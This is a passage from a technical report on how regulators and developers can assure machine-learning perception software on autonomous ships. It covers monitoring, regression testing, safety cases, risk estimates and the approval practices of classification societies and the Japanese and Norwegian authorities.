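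### Is it enough for software to know its limits?

Murray and colleagues propose that software call an operator whenever its uncertainty is high. They suggest running a network repeatedly with randomly chosen weights removed and treating widely scattered answers as a sign of uncertainty. Approval could then depend on whether the software predicts its limitations and an operator can take over in time, rather than on high accuracy in every situation.

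Perception software may be confidently wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, a larger share of a fog-trained detector's reports were false as the fog thickened, but the confidence of its correct detections clustered near 0.8 at every fog level. A detector's high confidence in the objects it finds is therefore weak evidence that it is working as well as it did in clear air.

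How well a detector's confidence matches its accuracy depends partly on its design. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy fell by up to 63 per cent at night. They also measured the gap between confidence and the share of detections that were correct. For example, if detections with 90 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, the gap is 20 points. This measure also leaves out missed objects. Detectors from the YOLO family had the smallest gaps.

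An invented example in the Bureau Veritas guidelines shows the same problem, apparently by accident. During an hour of heavy rain, the logged confidence, error rate and response time all stay within their limits, even though radar noise causes a false collision warning and the system switches to manual control. The example also doesn't explain how a ship could calculate an error rate in service without ground truth.

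Murray and colleagues' argument, like the Code's ODD clause, works better for visibility than for unfamiliar vessels. The developer should therefore test the monitors in the same sea trial as the detector and count silent misses, in which the software fails to detect a boat and no monitor raises an alert. If the software misses 5 per cent of small boats and the monitors raise an alert in 60 per cent of those cases, the silent miss rate is 2 per cent. Because a monitor that sounds constantly would have no silent misses, the developer must also report the number of false alerts.

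### Which changes need new tests

Bureau Veritas recommends a new approval when a change affects the operational context, which includes the system's purpose, limits and conditions of use. It also recommends that every update go through all stages of development again, with new evaluation and validation reports. The approval trigger has the same gap as the Code's survey clause, because retraining can raise the miss rate without affecting the operational context.

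A better trigger is any change that could alter the object list. The amount of testing can then depend on the change, as in these examples for the cargo ship.

| Change | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Display or logging code | Replay produces an identical object list |
| Replacement camera of the same model | Alignment check and a short trial with known targets |
| Different image resolution, confidence threshold or matching gate | Replay in every condition within the ODD |
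| Retrained detector | Replay, new encounters and recalibrated monitors |
| New type of sensor, wider ODD or very different route | New sea trial and approval of the revised limits |

Changes to settings deserve more suspicion than they usually get, even when they seem like harmless improvements. In the drone study, a detector trained on 640-pixel images found 72 per cent of small drones at the second of ten fog levels. Running it at 1,280 pixels without retraining reduced that to 55 per cent.

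Retraining also affects the monitors because it changes the network's raw scores. The old energy threshold may then accept unfamiliar images or reject ordinary ones, so the developer has to recalculate it and any conformal margins before installing the new version.

### Comparing the old and new versions

A regression test checks that an update has not broken anything that worked before. With conventional software, the developer can often require identical outputs. A retrained detector's outputs will differ from the previous version's in many small ways, so the developer has to replay the same recordings through both versions and compare the results encounter by encounter. The table shows a hypothetical replay with small boats.

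| Condition | Encounters | Old version's misses | New version's misses | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 900 | 30 | 10 | 23 | 3 |
| Dusk | 100 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 15 |

The overall miss rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent, but at dusk it rises from 20 to 30 per cent. The two versions give different results in 14 dusk encounters, and the new one does worse in 12 of them. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 1 per cent of the time. An Administration should reject this update for use at dusk, regardless of the overall miss rate.

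The comparison also has to include false alarms, because in the drone study, training on fog slightly increased the share of false detections in clear air. It has to cover the whole chain from the sensors to the object list, because a tracker set up for the old detector's position errors may become overconfident when those errors change. Murray and colleagues name backwards compatibility as a difficulty with retrained models.

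The assessor should add test encounters that the developer has not seen. The new version can also run alongside the old one on the ship for a few weeks without controlling anything, while the software logs each object that only one version reports. The owner should keep the old version ready to restore.

### Revising the original claims with service data

A log of the object list records late detections. If a drifting boat first appears in the list at 600 metres, it was almost certainly on the water when the ship was 1.9 km away, so the software detected it late. A miss, as Taylor and colleagues observe, leaves no trace at run time, but the owner can still find some misses afterwards. A slower, more powerful detector on shore can search the stored recordings for boats that never entered the list, and fishermen, pilots and harbour staff can report close passes that the ship did not register.

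Suppose the ship meets 40 small boats on a collision course in its first year and detects five of them too late. Software at the 5 per cent limit would have five or more late detections in only about one such year in 20. That is a good reason to reopen the claim, especially since other late detections may have gone unnoticed. The owner could restrict the ship to better visibility while the developer investigates.

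Waiting for misses is slow, so the owner should also track the distance at which small boats first enter the list. If the median falls from 2.4 to 2.1 km over a season, something has probably changed, even if every boat still appears in time. The cause could be an ageing camera, different boats or more haze, which the logged conditions help to tell apart.

Near-miss reports help find failures, but they cannot be used to calculate a miss rate because nobody reports the boats that passed without trouble. After a report that the ship passed close to an unfamiliar type of canoe, the developer should search the recordings for similar boats, add them to the tests and correct any claim that covered them. The MASS Code requires logs to be kept for 30 days, but a report may arrive later, so the owner should keep raw sensor data from close passes for longer.

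Logs can also show whether traffic still matches the weights used to calculate the original miss rate, such as the 12 per cent of small-boat encounters assumed to happen at dusk. If the software misses more boats at dusk, the logs will undercount those encounters, so the true share is probably higher than the logged one.

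## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

The developer of the cargo ship's software now has trial results, replay logs, image counts and alarm tests. None of them alone shows that the ship will detect the wooden boat in time. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and says the rail, nuclear and defence industries now use it widely.

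### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. In their terms, a claim is a statement about the system, such as "the software misses no more than 5 per cent of small boats". Evidence is the facts offered to support the claim, such as the log of a sea trial. The argument explains why those facts justify the claim, for instance because the trial used the same software version as the ship and included boats like those on the ship's route. An assumption is a claim that nobody justifies.

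A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the safety case. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false, as when fishermen report that the ship passed close to them without reacting. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without suggesting that the claim is false. Suppose every target boat in a trial carried its position logger on a metal mast, which strengthened the radar echo. The count of missed detections would still be correct, but it would be weak evidence of how well the software detects wooden boats without masts.

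Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in boxes that branch down to the evidence. Hawkins recommends keeping the argument about risk separate from the argument about why anyone should trust the evidence. The calibration record of a visibility meter, for example, belongs in the second argument. Mixing the two produces long cases in which readers lose track of the risks.

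### What each AMLAS stage yields for a ship's detector

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York method for building the part of the safety case that covers a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. These run alongside development, and the developer often has to return to an earlier stage. The right column applies the stages to the cargo ship's camera detector.

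| Stage | Evidence for the ship's detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The ship's hazards, sensors and route, and the share of the detection task that falls to the camera |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness figures for the network, with a review or simulation showing that they are strict enough for the ship |
| 3. Data | Separate images for development, internal testing and verification, with checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
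| 4. Learning | A log of design choices and reasons, and internal test results for the candidate versions |
| 5. Verification | Results on images kept from the developers, plus mathematical proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | Repeat tests on the ship's own computer and cameras, a list of assumptions, and a monitoring plan |

A case can most easily go wrong at Stage 2. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this stage with a car that must recognise stop signs. The detector should find a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then combine all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. More accurate boxes could offset missed signs in that score, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that a single threshold can rarely define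 safe performance. They ask the developer to show that the threshold satisfies the three original requirements, but testing those directly would be simpler.

The false-report limit of 1 per cent of frames would not suit a ship either. At ten frames a second, it would allow 360 false reports an hour, and the tracker would have to remove nearly all of them to meet the specimen limit of one an hour.

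A similar mistake is possible in Stage 3. In the car example, the developer balances the data by merging rare wildlife warning signs into one class. Merging canoes, rafts and dinghies into "small craft" would also even out the class totals, but the dataset would still have hardly any images of outrigger canoes.

Stage 6 covers network compression, a change that is easy to forget. Onboard computers often run a compressed version of the network that stores its weights less precisely, so the developer has to repeat the verification tests on that version, especially for boats only a few pixels high.

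AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements allocated to that component are correct. The radar, the tracker and the ship's turning ability need separate arguments. The original guidance, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), allows a lighter burden on the learned component where a conventional one provides backup. Radar could justify a lighter burden for the camera, but only in conditions where the radar detects the boats that the camera misses.

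*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and making it stricter as human supervision decreases. Paterson and colleagues still list three open questions: how to define precise safety metrics, how to justify the data requirements, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid in service.

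### A safety case for the wooden boat

The top claim is the example requirement that, in at least 95 per cent of encounters under the stated conditions, the software lists a small open boat at least 300 seconds before the vessels would meet. The results in the table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement:** 300 seconds is enough to avoid the boat | Measured turning data, loaded and empty; simulated encounters with exactly 300 seconds' warning | The tolerable miss rate depends on a guess at how many boats the ship will meet |
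| **Data:** the images represent the boats and waters on the route | Image counts by place, boat type, light, weather and distance; a trial version trained without one boat type | Boat types that nobody thought to list |
| **Test:** the installed version misses no more than 5 per cent | Blind sea trial with 208 passes and five misses | Few passes close to several limits at once |
| **Fusion:** the tracker keeps the boats that the sensors detect | Replays with missing, late, frozen and misaligned sensors; checks of stated uncertainty for small boats | Conditions that weaken camera and radar together |
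| **Monitoring:** the ship responds in time when it leaves the tested conditions | Alarm tests; count of silent misses during the trial | An unfamiliar boat that triggers neither a detection nor an alert |

The sea trial is the main evidence. The data and fusion claims are reasons to expect similar results with other boats and after small faults, and the requirement claim is the reason that 300 seconds matters. The top claim covers only the stated conditions, so it would remain true even if the ship sailed blindly through fog. The case therefore also needs the monitoring claim, because without working monitors the ship could be dangerous even if the rest of the argument were sound.

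The last column suggests a defeater that no single test would reveal. Haze and waves together could hide a boat from both sensors while each condition stays within its limit. When visibility is at the 3-mile limit, the camera in the earlier haze example can detect a boat only within 1.6 km, so at 3.4 km, detecting a boat approaching at 10 knots depends on the radar. At that distance, the radar beam covers about 890 square metres of sea. If the waves reflect as strongly as in the earlier radar example, the boat needs a radar cross-section of 0.82 square metres to be detected, but it has only 0.5. Averaging several echoes may still allow the radar to detect it.

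Suppose only 12 of the 208 passes combined poor visibility with high waves, and three of the five misses occurred in those 12. The trial would still support the 5 per cent claim overall, but the miss rate in those conditions would be 25 per cent.

Hawkins gives five ways to answer such a challenge:

- **Rebut it.** The developer could stage many more passes in haze and waves, but the three misses would still count.
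- **Change the system or the argument.** Requiring visibility of about 6.5 nautical miles whenever waves exceed 1 metre would let the camera detect the approaching boat at 3.4 km without the radar.
- **Add a confidence argument.** This suits doubts about the evidence itself, such as whether the position loggers were accurate.
- **Add an operational argument.** If the case assumes clean camera windows, the owner has to show that someone cleans them.
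- **Monitor for it.** The ship would need to check visibility and wave height together, because separate limits would not trigger an alert.

The best answer here is to make the change and enforce it with a monitor. The owner loses some days of unattended operation as a result, which is probably why a developer would prefer to argue that the overall result is good enough.

### From a missed boat to harm

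The case so far ends with a late detection, but to judge whether 5 per cent is tolerable, an Administration also needs to know what late detections lead to. Safety engineers often use a fault tree, which works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Nico Jungbauer of TKMS Atlas Elektronik, a German naval electronics company, points out that the tree stops at a neural network, because nobody can list the basic faults inside it. Jungbauer proposes using explanation tools to break "AI error" into specific weaknesses, such as recognising a ship by the texture of the water instead of its hull. This could help a developer correct a weakness, but it would not show how often that weakness matters.

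Simon Kupjetz of the Fraunhofer institute LBF in Darmstadt presented another approach in 2026, which treats the vision model as a component with measured error rates. The rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model labels each type of object correctly or as something else. They go into a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables influencing it. Visibility, sea state and sensor faults also affect the result.

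Kupjetz then gives each perception failure a severity from I (catastrophic) to IV (negligible), using the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E. An analyst can change one input, such as the error rate in poor visibility, and see how the share of situations in each severity category shifts.

The simplified calculation below uses the small-boat results from the earlier imaginary trial of 1,000 encounters. The chance that a missed detection ends in a fatal collision is a guess, as it would be for most real ships.

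| Light | Share of small-boat encounters | Miss rate | Chance that a miss is fatal | Fatal collisions per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 88% | 2.7% | 5% | 0.12% |
| Dusk | 12% | 40% | 20% | 0.96% |
| Both | 100% | 7.2% | | **1.08%** |

With 40 such encounters a year, the ship would cause a fatal collision about every 2.3 years, and nearly nine in ten of these collisions would happen at dusk. If the guess for dusk were 5 per cent instead of 20, the same test data would give an interval of about seven years.

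Kupjetz's severity categories reflect the worst credible consequence of each failure, so every missed boat with people in it would probably count as catastrophic. On that basis, a fatal accident would be credible in 7.2 per cent of encounters. Treating this figure as an accident rate would overstate the danger nearly sevenfold.

The error rates need as much scrutiny as the guesses. Kupjetz's case study used one vision model and a public dataset, and left multiple sensors, hardware failures and sea-trial data for later work. The confusion matrix also needs a column for "nothing detected". Without it, the calculation leaves out the wooden boat when the model misses it.

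Even so, measured error rates are better than the usual inputs. *A multi-method approach to navigational risk assessment for maritime autonomous surface ships* feeds its Bayesian network with expert judgements weighted by reliability. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) defines its probabilities as degrees of belief and acknowledges that its network does not express the uncertainty in the knowledge behind them. A Submitter should therefore recalculate the risk using the highest and lowest plausible values of each guess, and give the Administration the full range of results.

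### Cases written to confirm a belief

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the accident, quoted by Hawkins, described that case as "riddled with errors" and found that it "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave also concluded that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss, so the accident is evidence against careless safety cases more than against safety cases in general.

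Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that carelessness is only part of the problem. Developers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. On the cargo ship, they might choose calm days for the trial, use familiar boats and dismiss the fishermen's report as unreliable. The conclusion could then be wrong even if every document in the case were accurate. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

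Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, says this statement drew particular attention to her work. Leveson's argument here is weaker, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation.

Diagrams can make the bias harder to spot. A symbol labelled "sea trial report" looks the same whether the trial had two passes or 208. The developer can easily fix this by writing the number of encounters, the misses and the software version inside the symbol.

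Independent review is the most common safeguard. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All of them used review, but only five described checking each step of the reasoning. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers may concentrate on presentation and usually know the system less well than its developers. A reviewer of the ship's case should therefore receive the log of every pass, including any the developer excluded, not just the summary.

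Explicit defeaters make the developer look for problems before the reviewer does. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used them. One said they revealed about 25 problems that the organisation's earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is encouraging, but it is one person's account. The practitioners also found it hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters, and some noted that rewording ordinary claims as defeaters can make a case look more thoroughly challenged than it is.

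*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) warns of similar gaming and proposes a standard record for each defeater. For the problem with haze and waves, the card would list the software version, the 12 passes, the conditions affected, the new visibility limit, the remaining risk and the events that reopen the question, such as a change of radar.

Confidence estimates are the most doubtful of the three replies. If the top claim needs all five supporting claims and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the assessor can be only 77 per cent sure of all five, assuming the doubts are independent. If they are not, the figure could be as low as 75 per cent. This is a useful warning against relying on many fairly good claims, but nobody can measure 95 per cent confidence that the images represent every boat on the route.

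Practitioners share these doubts. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and at most two had used one on a real system. Diemert and colleagues also cite a review that had little success reproducing published examples and found some of the results implausible. It is more sensible to give numbers for what the developer has counted and describe the other doubts in words.

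### Whether safety cases improve decisions

There is surprisingly little evidence for the value of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at York, where much of the method originated, yet their paper *Safety Cases* describes this evidence as poor. They argue that a fair comparison would set safety cases against other uses of the same money and effort.

The most detailed recent study of an assurance case concerns the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) built the case from public documents. Building it took 91.9 working days, and it has 506 elements, including 105 defeaters (possible reasons the argument could fail). CERN's experts confirmed ten relevant defeaters that those documents did not explain in detail.

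This shows that the method can expose gaps in documentation, but CERN's engineers may have dealt with the dangers in internal documents. Viger and colleagues calculate that they identified 94 per cent of the relevant defeaters, but the total includes only those that they or the CERN reviewers thought of. They built the case long after the collider entered service, too late to influence its original design, and did not measure whether it changed any decision. Only six of the 19 practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues said they had used an assessment of confidence in a case to help decide whether to deploy a system.

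If a day of sea trials takes four people, the same 92 working days would staff 23 days at sea, enough for about 550 passes at 24 a day. A safety case for one perception system should be much smaller than CERN's, but a developer with only 20 passes would do better to stage more of them before drawing a large diagram.

A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give two groups of assessors the same records of 208 passes, give the safety case to only one of them, and count how many assessors in each group notice the three misses in haze and high waves.

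## How regulators can assess robustness without prescribing a design

A regulator can judge perception software in five ways without choosing its sensors or algorithms. The regulator can review a safety case, test the software on standard targets, have a third party test it on encounters the developer has never seen, audit how the developer built it, or approve the ship within narrow limits and relax them as experience grows.

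| Method | What the regulator must see | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard targets | A log of every pass, with the target's true position | Weak or misaligned sensors | Boats unlike the target |
| Secret test set | Scores on encounters unknown to the developer | Software tuned to familiar examples | Sensors and conditions that the set does not include |
| Audit of development | Data records, labelling rules, version history, failed tests | Test images reused in training; missing boat types | A careful process that still produces a poor detector |
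| Safety case review | The argument, its assumptions and the full trial log | Gaps between separate pieces of evidence | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| Provisional approval | Logs and defect reports from limited service | Faults that appear only in daily use | Boats that neither the software nor anyone else noticed |

### Cheating, and the cost to a small firm

The costs below assume illustrative prices of €15,000 a day for a ship, target boats and crew, and €800 per working day for an engineer.

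Testing with standard targets is the cheapest method, at €30,000 for two days at sea, but the developer can improve the result by training the software on the target or waiting for calm weather. The blind trial with 208 passes takes nine days and costs €135,000, which a company of ten people could hardly afford for every new version.

Applicants can share the cost of a secret test set. If a third party spends €630,000 to record 1,000 encounters in 42 days, 20 applicants could share that for €31,500 each. However, recordings suit only the sensors that made them. A firm with a new type of radar, or with cameras at twice the height, cannot use them, so the method favours the sensors the third party bought. The third party could instead keep the boats and the schedule secret and run the trial on each applicant's own ship, but then each applicant would be back to paying the full €135,000. Developers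 can also cheat by finding out where the recordings are made. If the third party always uses the same bay, developers will collect their training images there.

An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. Bureau Veritas lists 18 items of documentation for a learned system in its guidance note NI692. If each takes five working days at €800 a day, the full set takes 90 days and costs €72,000. Those 90 days are about 4 per cent of a year's work for a firm of ten people and less than 0.1 per cent for a firm of 500. A developer can write missing records afterwards, so the auditor should ask for time-stamped version histories and the results of failed experiments, which are harder to invent.

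If a safety case takes half as long to prepare as the one for CERN's collider, it costs about €37,000, plus an independent reviewer's fee. The easiest way to cheat is to leave out unfavourable evidence, and only access to the complete records prevents this.

Provisional approval costs little at first, but the owner keeps paying for extra officers or an escort until the regulator relaxes the limits. An owner can build a clean record in quiet waters and then ask to work in busy ones, so the regulator should count encounters in each condition instead of months in service. A ship that meets 40 small boats a year, 12 per cent of them at dusk, needs more than 12 years to collect 59 dusk encounters. Ten sister ships with the same software need 15 months between them. Because encounters accumulate so slowly, permission to sail at dusk will usually depend on a staged trial.

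Limited service is better at revealing faults that nobody would think to test for. According to Kongsberg, seagulls nested on the satellite antennas of the uncrewed Norwegian vessel Reach Remote 1 and occasionally interrupted the connection.

For the cargo ship, an Administration could combine the methods to save money. It could require a blind sea trial to test detection of small boats, and accept shared recordings for large ships if the cargo ship's sensors match those used to make the recordings. The audit could be limited to records that show whether these tests were fair, such as the training data and the installed version. A short safety case would connect the results, and the ship would begin with daylight voyages.

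### How DNV and ClassNK examine a system

DNV's guideline CG-0264 and the MASS Code both start from the IMO guidelines on equivalent designs. Where the flag state agrees, DNV acts as a third party and uses CG-0264 to check that an autonomous or remotely operated ship is at least as safe as a conventional one. Of the five methods, this is closest to reviewing a safety case.

DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, for autonomous and remotely operated ships, describe a ship's approved arrangement. Each notation states the function (navigation, engineering, operations or safety), the mode (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy), and whether control is on board, off the ship or both. Owners can combine these as needed, so the scheme suits many designs. A port official can learn from the notation who or what controls the ship, but not how far away the software detects a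 small boat.

*Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (Tomoaki Yamada, 2026) describes how the Japanese classification society ClassNK examines new subsystems separately before it judges the whole system. The supplier submits a concept of operations, functional requirements, a risk assessment, records of the development process and test results. The company that installs the system adds its operational design domain and its version control documents. A surveyor attends the factory test, the onboard test and the sea trial.

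This approach combines an audit with attended tests, and the version documents should help expose a mismatch between the tested and installed software. But the software test that Yamada describes in detail uses simulated traffic, and its measures include passing distances, changes of bearing and the ship's track. These measures show how well the system manoeuvres around ships it already knows about.

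ClassNK's notation has a field for the level of autonomy. Level 1 systems support human decisions, level 2 systems work under human monitoring, and level 3 systems need basically no human intervention. The last field gives the phase of the voyage, such as harbour or open sea. The container ship Genbu's notation, "AUTO-Nav2(All)", therefore covers the voyage from berth to berth, but only with people monitoring the system.

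### What the scores in NI692 would establish

NI692 comes closest to a numerical test of robustness. It includes a specimen evaluation report for a learned model, with these accuracy scores.

| Test | Minimum required | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial changes to the images | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Images unlike the training data | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The specimen accepts both results, although the lowest scores are below the minimum. For another measure, the overlap between boxes, it specifies that the limit applies to the average, but it does not specify this here or explain what the lowest scores refer to. If 0.76 is the score for small boats, the average hides the low score of the group most at risk.

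The adversarial test uses the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the network's error:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, L is the network's error, and ∇L shows how that error responds to each pixel. The specimen gives no value for ε, so the score of 0.88 has no clear meaning. Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.92 on unaltered images and falls by 0.04 for each brightness step by which the tester changes the pixels of an ordinary 8-bit image. The network scores 0.88 and passes at one step but scores 0.84 and fails at two, though a person would notice neither change.

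The attack is also mild. It takes a single step, and attackers who repeat smaller steps usually do more damage. They would need access to the ship's computers to alter every pixel this way, but not to use a painted patch or send a false AIS message. Passing the test therefore gives little assurance about attacks by outsiders and none about performance in fog.

Accuracy is a poor measure for a lookout because the sea is mostly empty. Suppose the software labels patches of the image as "boat" or "no boat", and 92 per cent of the patches contain only water. A program that always answers "no boat" scores 0.92 on ordinary images and under any attack. It also passes the test on unfamiliar images if they have the same share of water. The program would score poorly on the specimen's overlap measure, but only if the scorer counts a missed boat as an overlap of zero.

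A detector's score on unfamiliar data depends on who chooses the data. If a set contains 80 ordinary ships photographed in a foreign port and 20 outrigger canoes, a detector that finds every ship and misses every canoe scores 0.80 and meets a threshold of 0.80. The score's reliability also depends on the number of images. With 41 correct answers out of 50, the score is 0.82, but the true accuracy could be as low as 0.71 at 95 per cent confidence. About 1,000 independent images are needed before a score of 0.82 shows that the true accuracy is above 0.80.

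These scores would still be useful for comparing versions. If the average under the same attack fell from 0.88 to 0.80 after retraining, the developer would have good reason to investigate. The scores would also show that the developer had at least tried to make the network fail. They would not establish a miss rate per encounter, and Bureau Veritas does not present them as a general standard. It asks the developer to justify each limit, though the specimen gives no reason for choosing 0.85 over 0.80 or 0.95.

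The note's other examples show what an audit can add. One training set consists mostly of daylight images, and another has few small vessels. The model is described as less accurate in poor light, yet the example operational envelope includes night. An auditor who compared these documents would ask for separate scores for small vessels and for darkness, and the scores shown in the specimen include neither. NI692 does not cover cybersecurity, which falls under another set of rules, or how a learned component works within a larger system, so the tracker and sensor fusion need a separate assessment.

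### Approval in principle and permission to operate

Full certification can come years after approval in principle. In March 2022, ClassNK and Bureau Veritas gave approval in principle to the shipping group NYK's concept for fully autonomous ships (NYK, 2022). The concept came from MEGURI2040, a Japanese programme for autonomous coastal shipping. The first ship in that programme received its full certificate as an autonomous ship in December 2025.

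Marine Link's *Austal Receives AiP for Autonomy Controller* (2025) reports a similar early approval from DNV. Austal's controller sits between the autonomous navigation system and the ship's machinery, and checks that the ship stays within its design limits. The arrangement is promising, but approval in principle does not show that the controller detects fog in time. Kongsberg Maritime expected full approval for another system, which moves the chief engineer's job ashore, only after a period of testing supervised by DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority.

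The approvals in the next table go further, but the last one covers a product and does not permit any ship to sail without a lookout.

| What was approved | By whom | Waters | Crew | Public evidence on perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel | Norwegian Maritime Authority, October 2025; later accepted by Britain | Norwegian gas field, then UK waters | Nobody on board; remote operators | The owner's statement that awareness matches or exceeds that of crewed ships |
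| Olympia Dream Seto, a ferry for 500 passengers | Japanese government, December 2025 | Seto Inland Sea | On board | A statement that the sensors worked properly there |
| Genbu, a container ship | Japanese government, January 2026; ClassNK notation | Japanese coast | People monitor the system | The inspection method and the meaning of the notation |
| HiNAS Control, a navigation assistant | DNV type approval, by April 2026 | No fixed route | Normal bridge team | A list of the functions that DNV checked |

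None of the announcements gives a detection range or a miss rate.

Reach Remote 1 is the closest of these to an unattended ship, but it is a weak precedent for perception software. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency calls it "fully autonomous" in *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), whereas its owner, Reach Subsea, describes operation "entirely through remote operations" in *Reach Remote 1* (2025). If people ashore are watching the camera images, a good safety record may be due more to their attention than to the software.

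A support vessel accompanied Reach Remote 1 from April 2025 so that people could observe it directly. On 11 October, Reach Remote 1 left for the Ormen Lange field without an escort. This is provisional approval in practice, and the escorted period probably revealed more than another document review would have. But if Reach Remote 1 had met small boats as often as the example cargo ship does, it would have met only about 20 in those six months, far fewer than the 59 needed to support a 5 per cent miss rate.

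The ferry received its certificate on 5 December 2025, according to The Nippon Foundation (2025), which finances MEGURI2040. It runs between Shin-Okayama and the island of Shodoshima, through busy waters with many islands and reefs. NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) explains that the certificate lets the ferry run as an autonomous ship with its crew but not the system's developers on board. The crew started cautiously, and the operator plans to use all the autonomous functions once the crew know the system better, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The roll-on/roll-off ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 passed its national inspection on 9 February 2026, according to Shipping Australia (2026).

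HiNAS Control comes from Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai. DNV reports that the Liberian ship registry gave the system approval in principle before it received type approval. Payne (2026) reports in *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* that the later validation took three years. Avikus says DNV checked the alarms, the display of navigational information and the control of the ship. The system also detects vessels and obstacles, but Avikus does not name detection among the functions checked.

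Avikus says that ships can now install the system "without additional verification". That would be risky if the system replaced the lookout, because its detection range would vary from ship to ship, but it is easier to accept when the system assists an officer on watch on the bridge.

### How Japan, Norway and Britain decide

Japan has the most detailed rules of the three. The transport ministry, MLIT, set them out in *自動運航船の安全基準・検査方法* (2025), its safety standards and inspection methods for autonomous ships. The system must continuously monitor other ships, sea marks, drifting objects, weather and visibility, along with the sights and sounds needed to judge the risk of collision. The standard does not set a detection range for any of these objects. It does require the system to combine the inputs of several sensors, which comes close to prescribing a design.

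The ministry expects the software and the crew to meet the requirements together, with a clear division of tasks. A certificate therefore shows that the two passed together, so a certified ship could still rely on an officer to see a wooden boat that its cameras miss.

*Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Midorikawa, 2026) describes a four-step inspection. Inspectors examine the design, the equipment before installation, and the ship after installation. The owner then receives a first certificate, which requires people to take part in every task of the autonomous system. The full certificate follows a survey at sea. This is another form of provisional approval, with a clear limit on what the ship may do at each stage.

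The tests for avoiding other ships are far more detailed than those for detecting them. Developers must run 84 basic encounters with one or two other ships, followed by more realistic scenarios, some derived from past accidents. Experts with experience of similar ships and waters judge the results. For perception, an inspector uses simulation or tests on real equipment to confirm that the system monitors all the necessary information. Midorikawa does not mention a minimum number of encounters for that check.

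*Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes a standard simulator that assumes the sensor data are complete and accurate. All eight route planners on the Japanese trial ships passed, but in every such test the drifting wooden boat would have been in the object list from the start, without perception software having to detect it. In MLIT's *検査の方法へのご意見と対応案*, the ministry's replies to comments on the draft method, one commenter asked how the simulation would work for a system that uses cameras. The ministry answered that developers would build the scenarios from simulated or recorded data, so the test could cover perception errors, but only if someone included them in the data.

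Japan's reporting duty is stronger. The captain or owner must report a defect if the system fails to perceive, decide or steer as intended within its design conditions and does not ask the crew to take over. This applies even if no accident follows, and the ministry may investigate and publish what it finds. The system must also keep its records for six months, whereas the MASS Code requires 30 days. These records include the radar picture and any data about the surroundings that the system uses directly to avoid collisions. Such a reporting duty could reveal many missed detections that raised no alarm, but only if someone notices them or searches the recordings.

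Norway decides case by case. Its guidance for ships with little or no crew, RSV 12-2020, gives applicants a general approach, and DNV supplies technical validation. According to Kongsberg, the Norwegian Maritime Authority required extensive reports and risk assessments before it let Reach Remote 1 sail without its escort. Case-by-case review suits unusual vessels, but the next applicant can't learn from the public documents what would have been enough.

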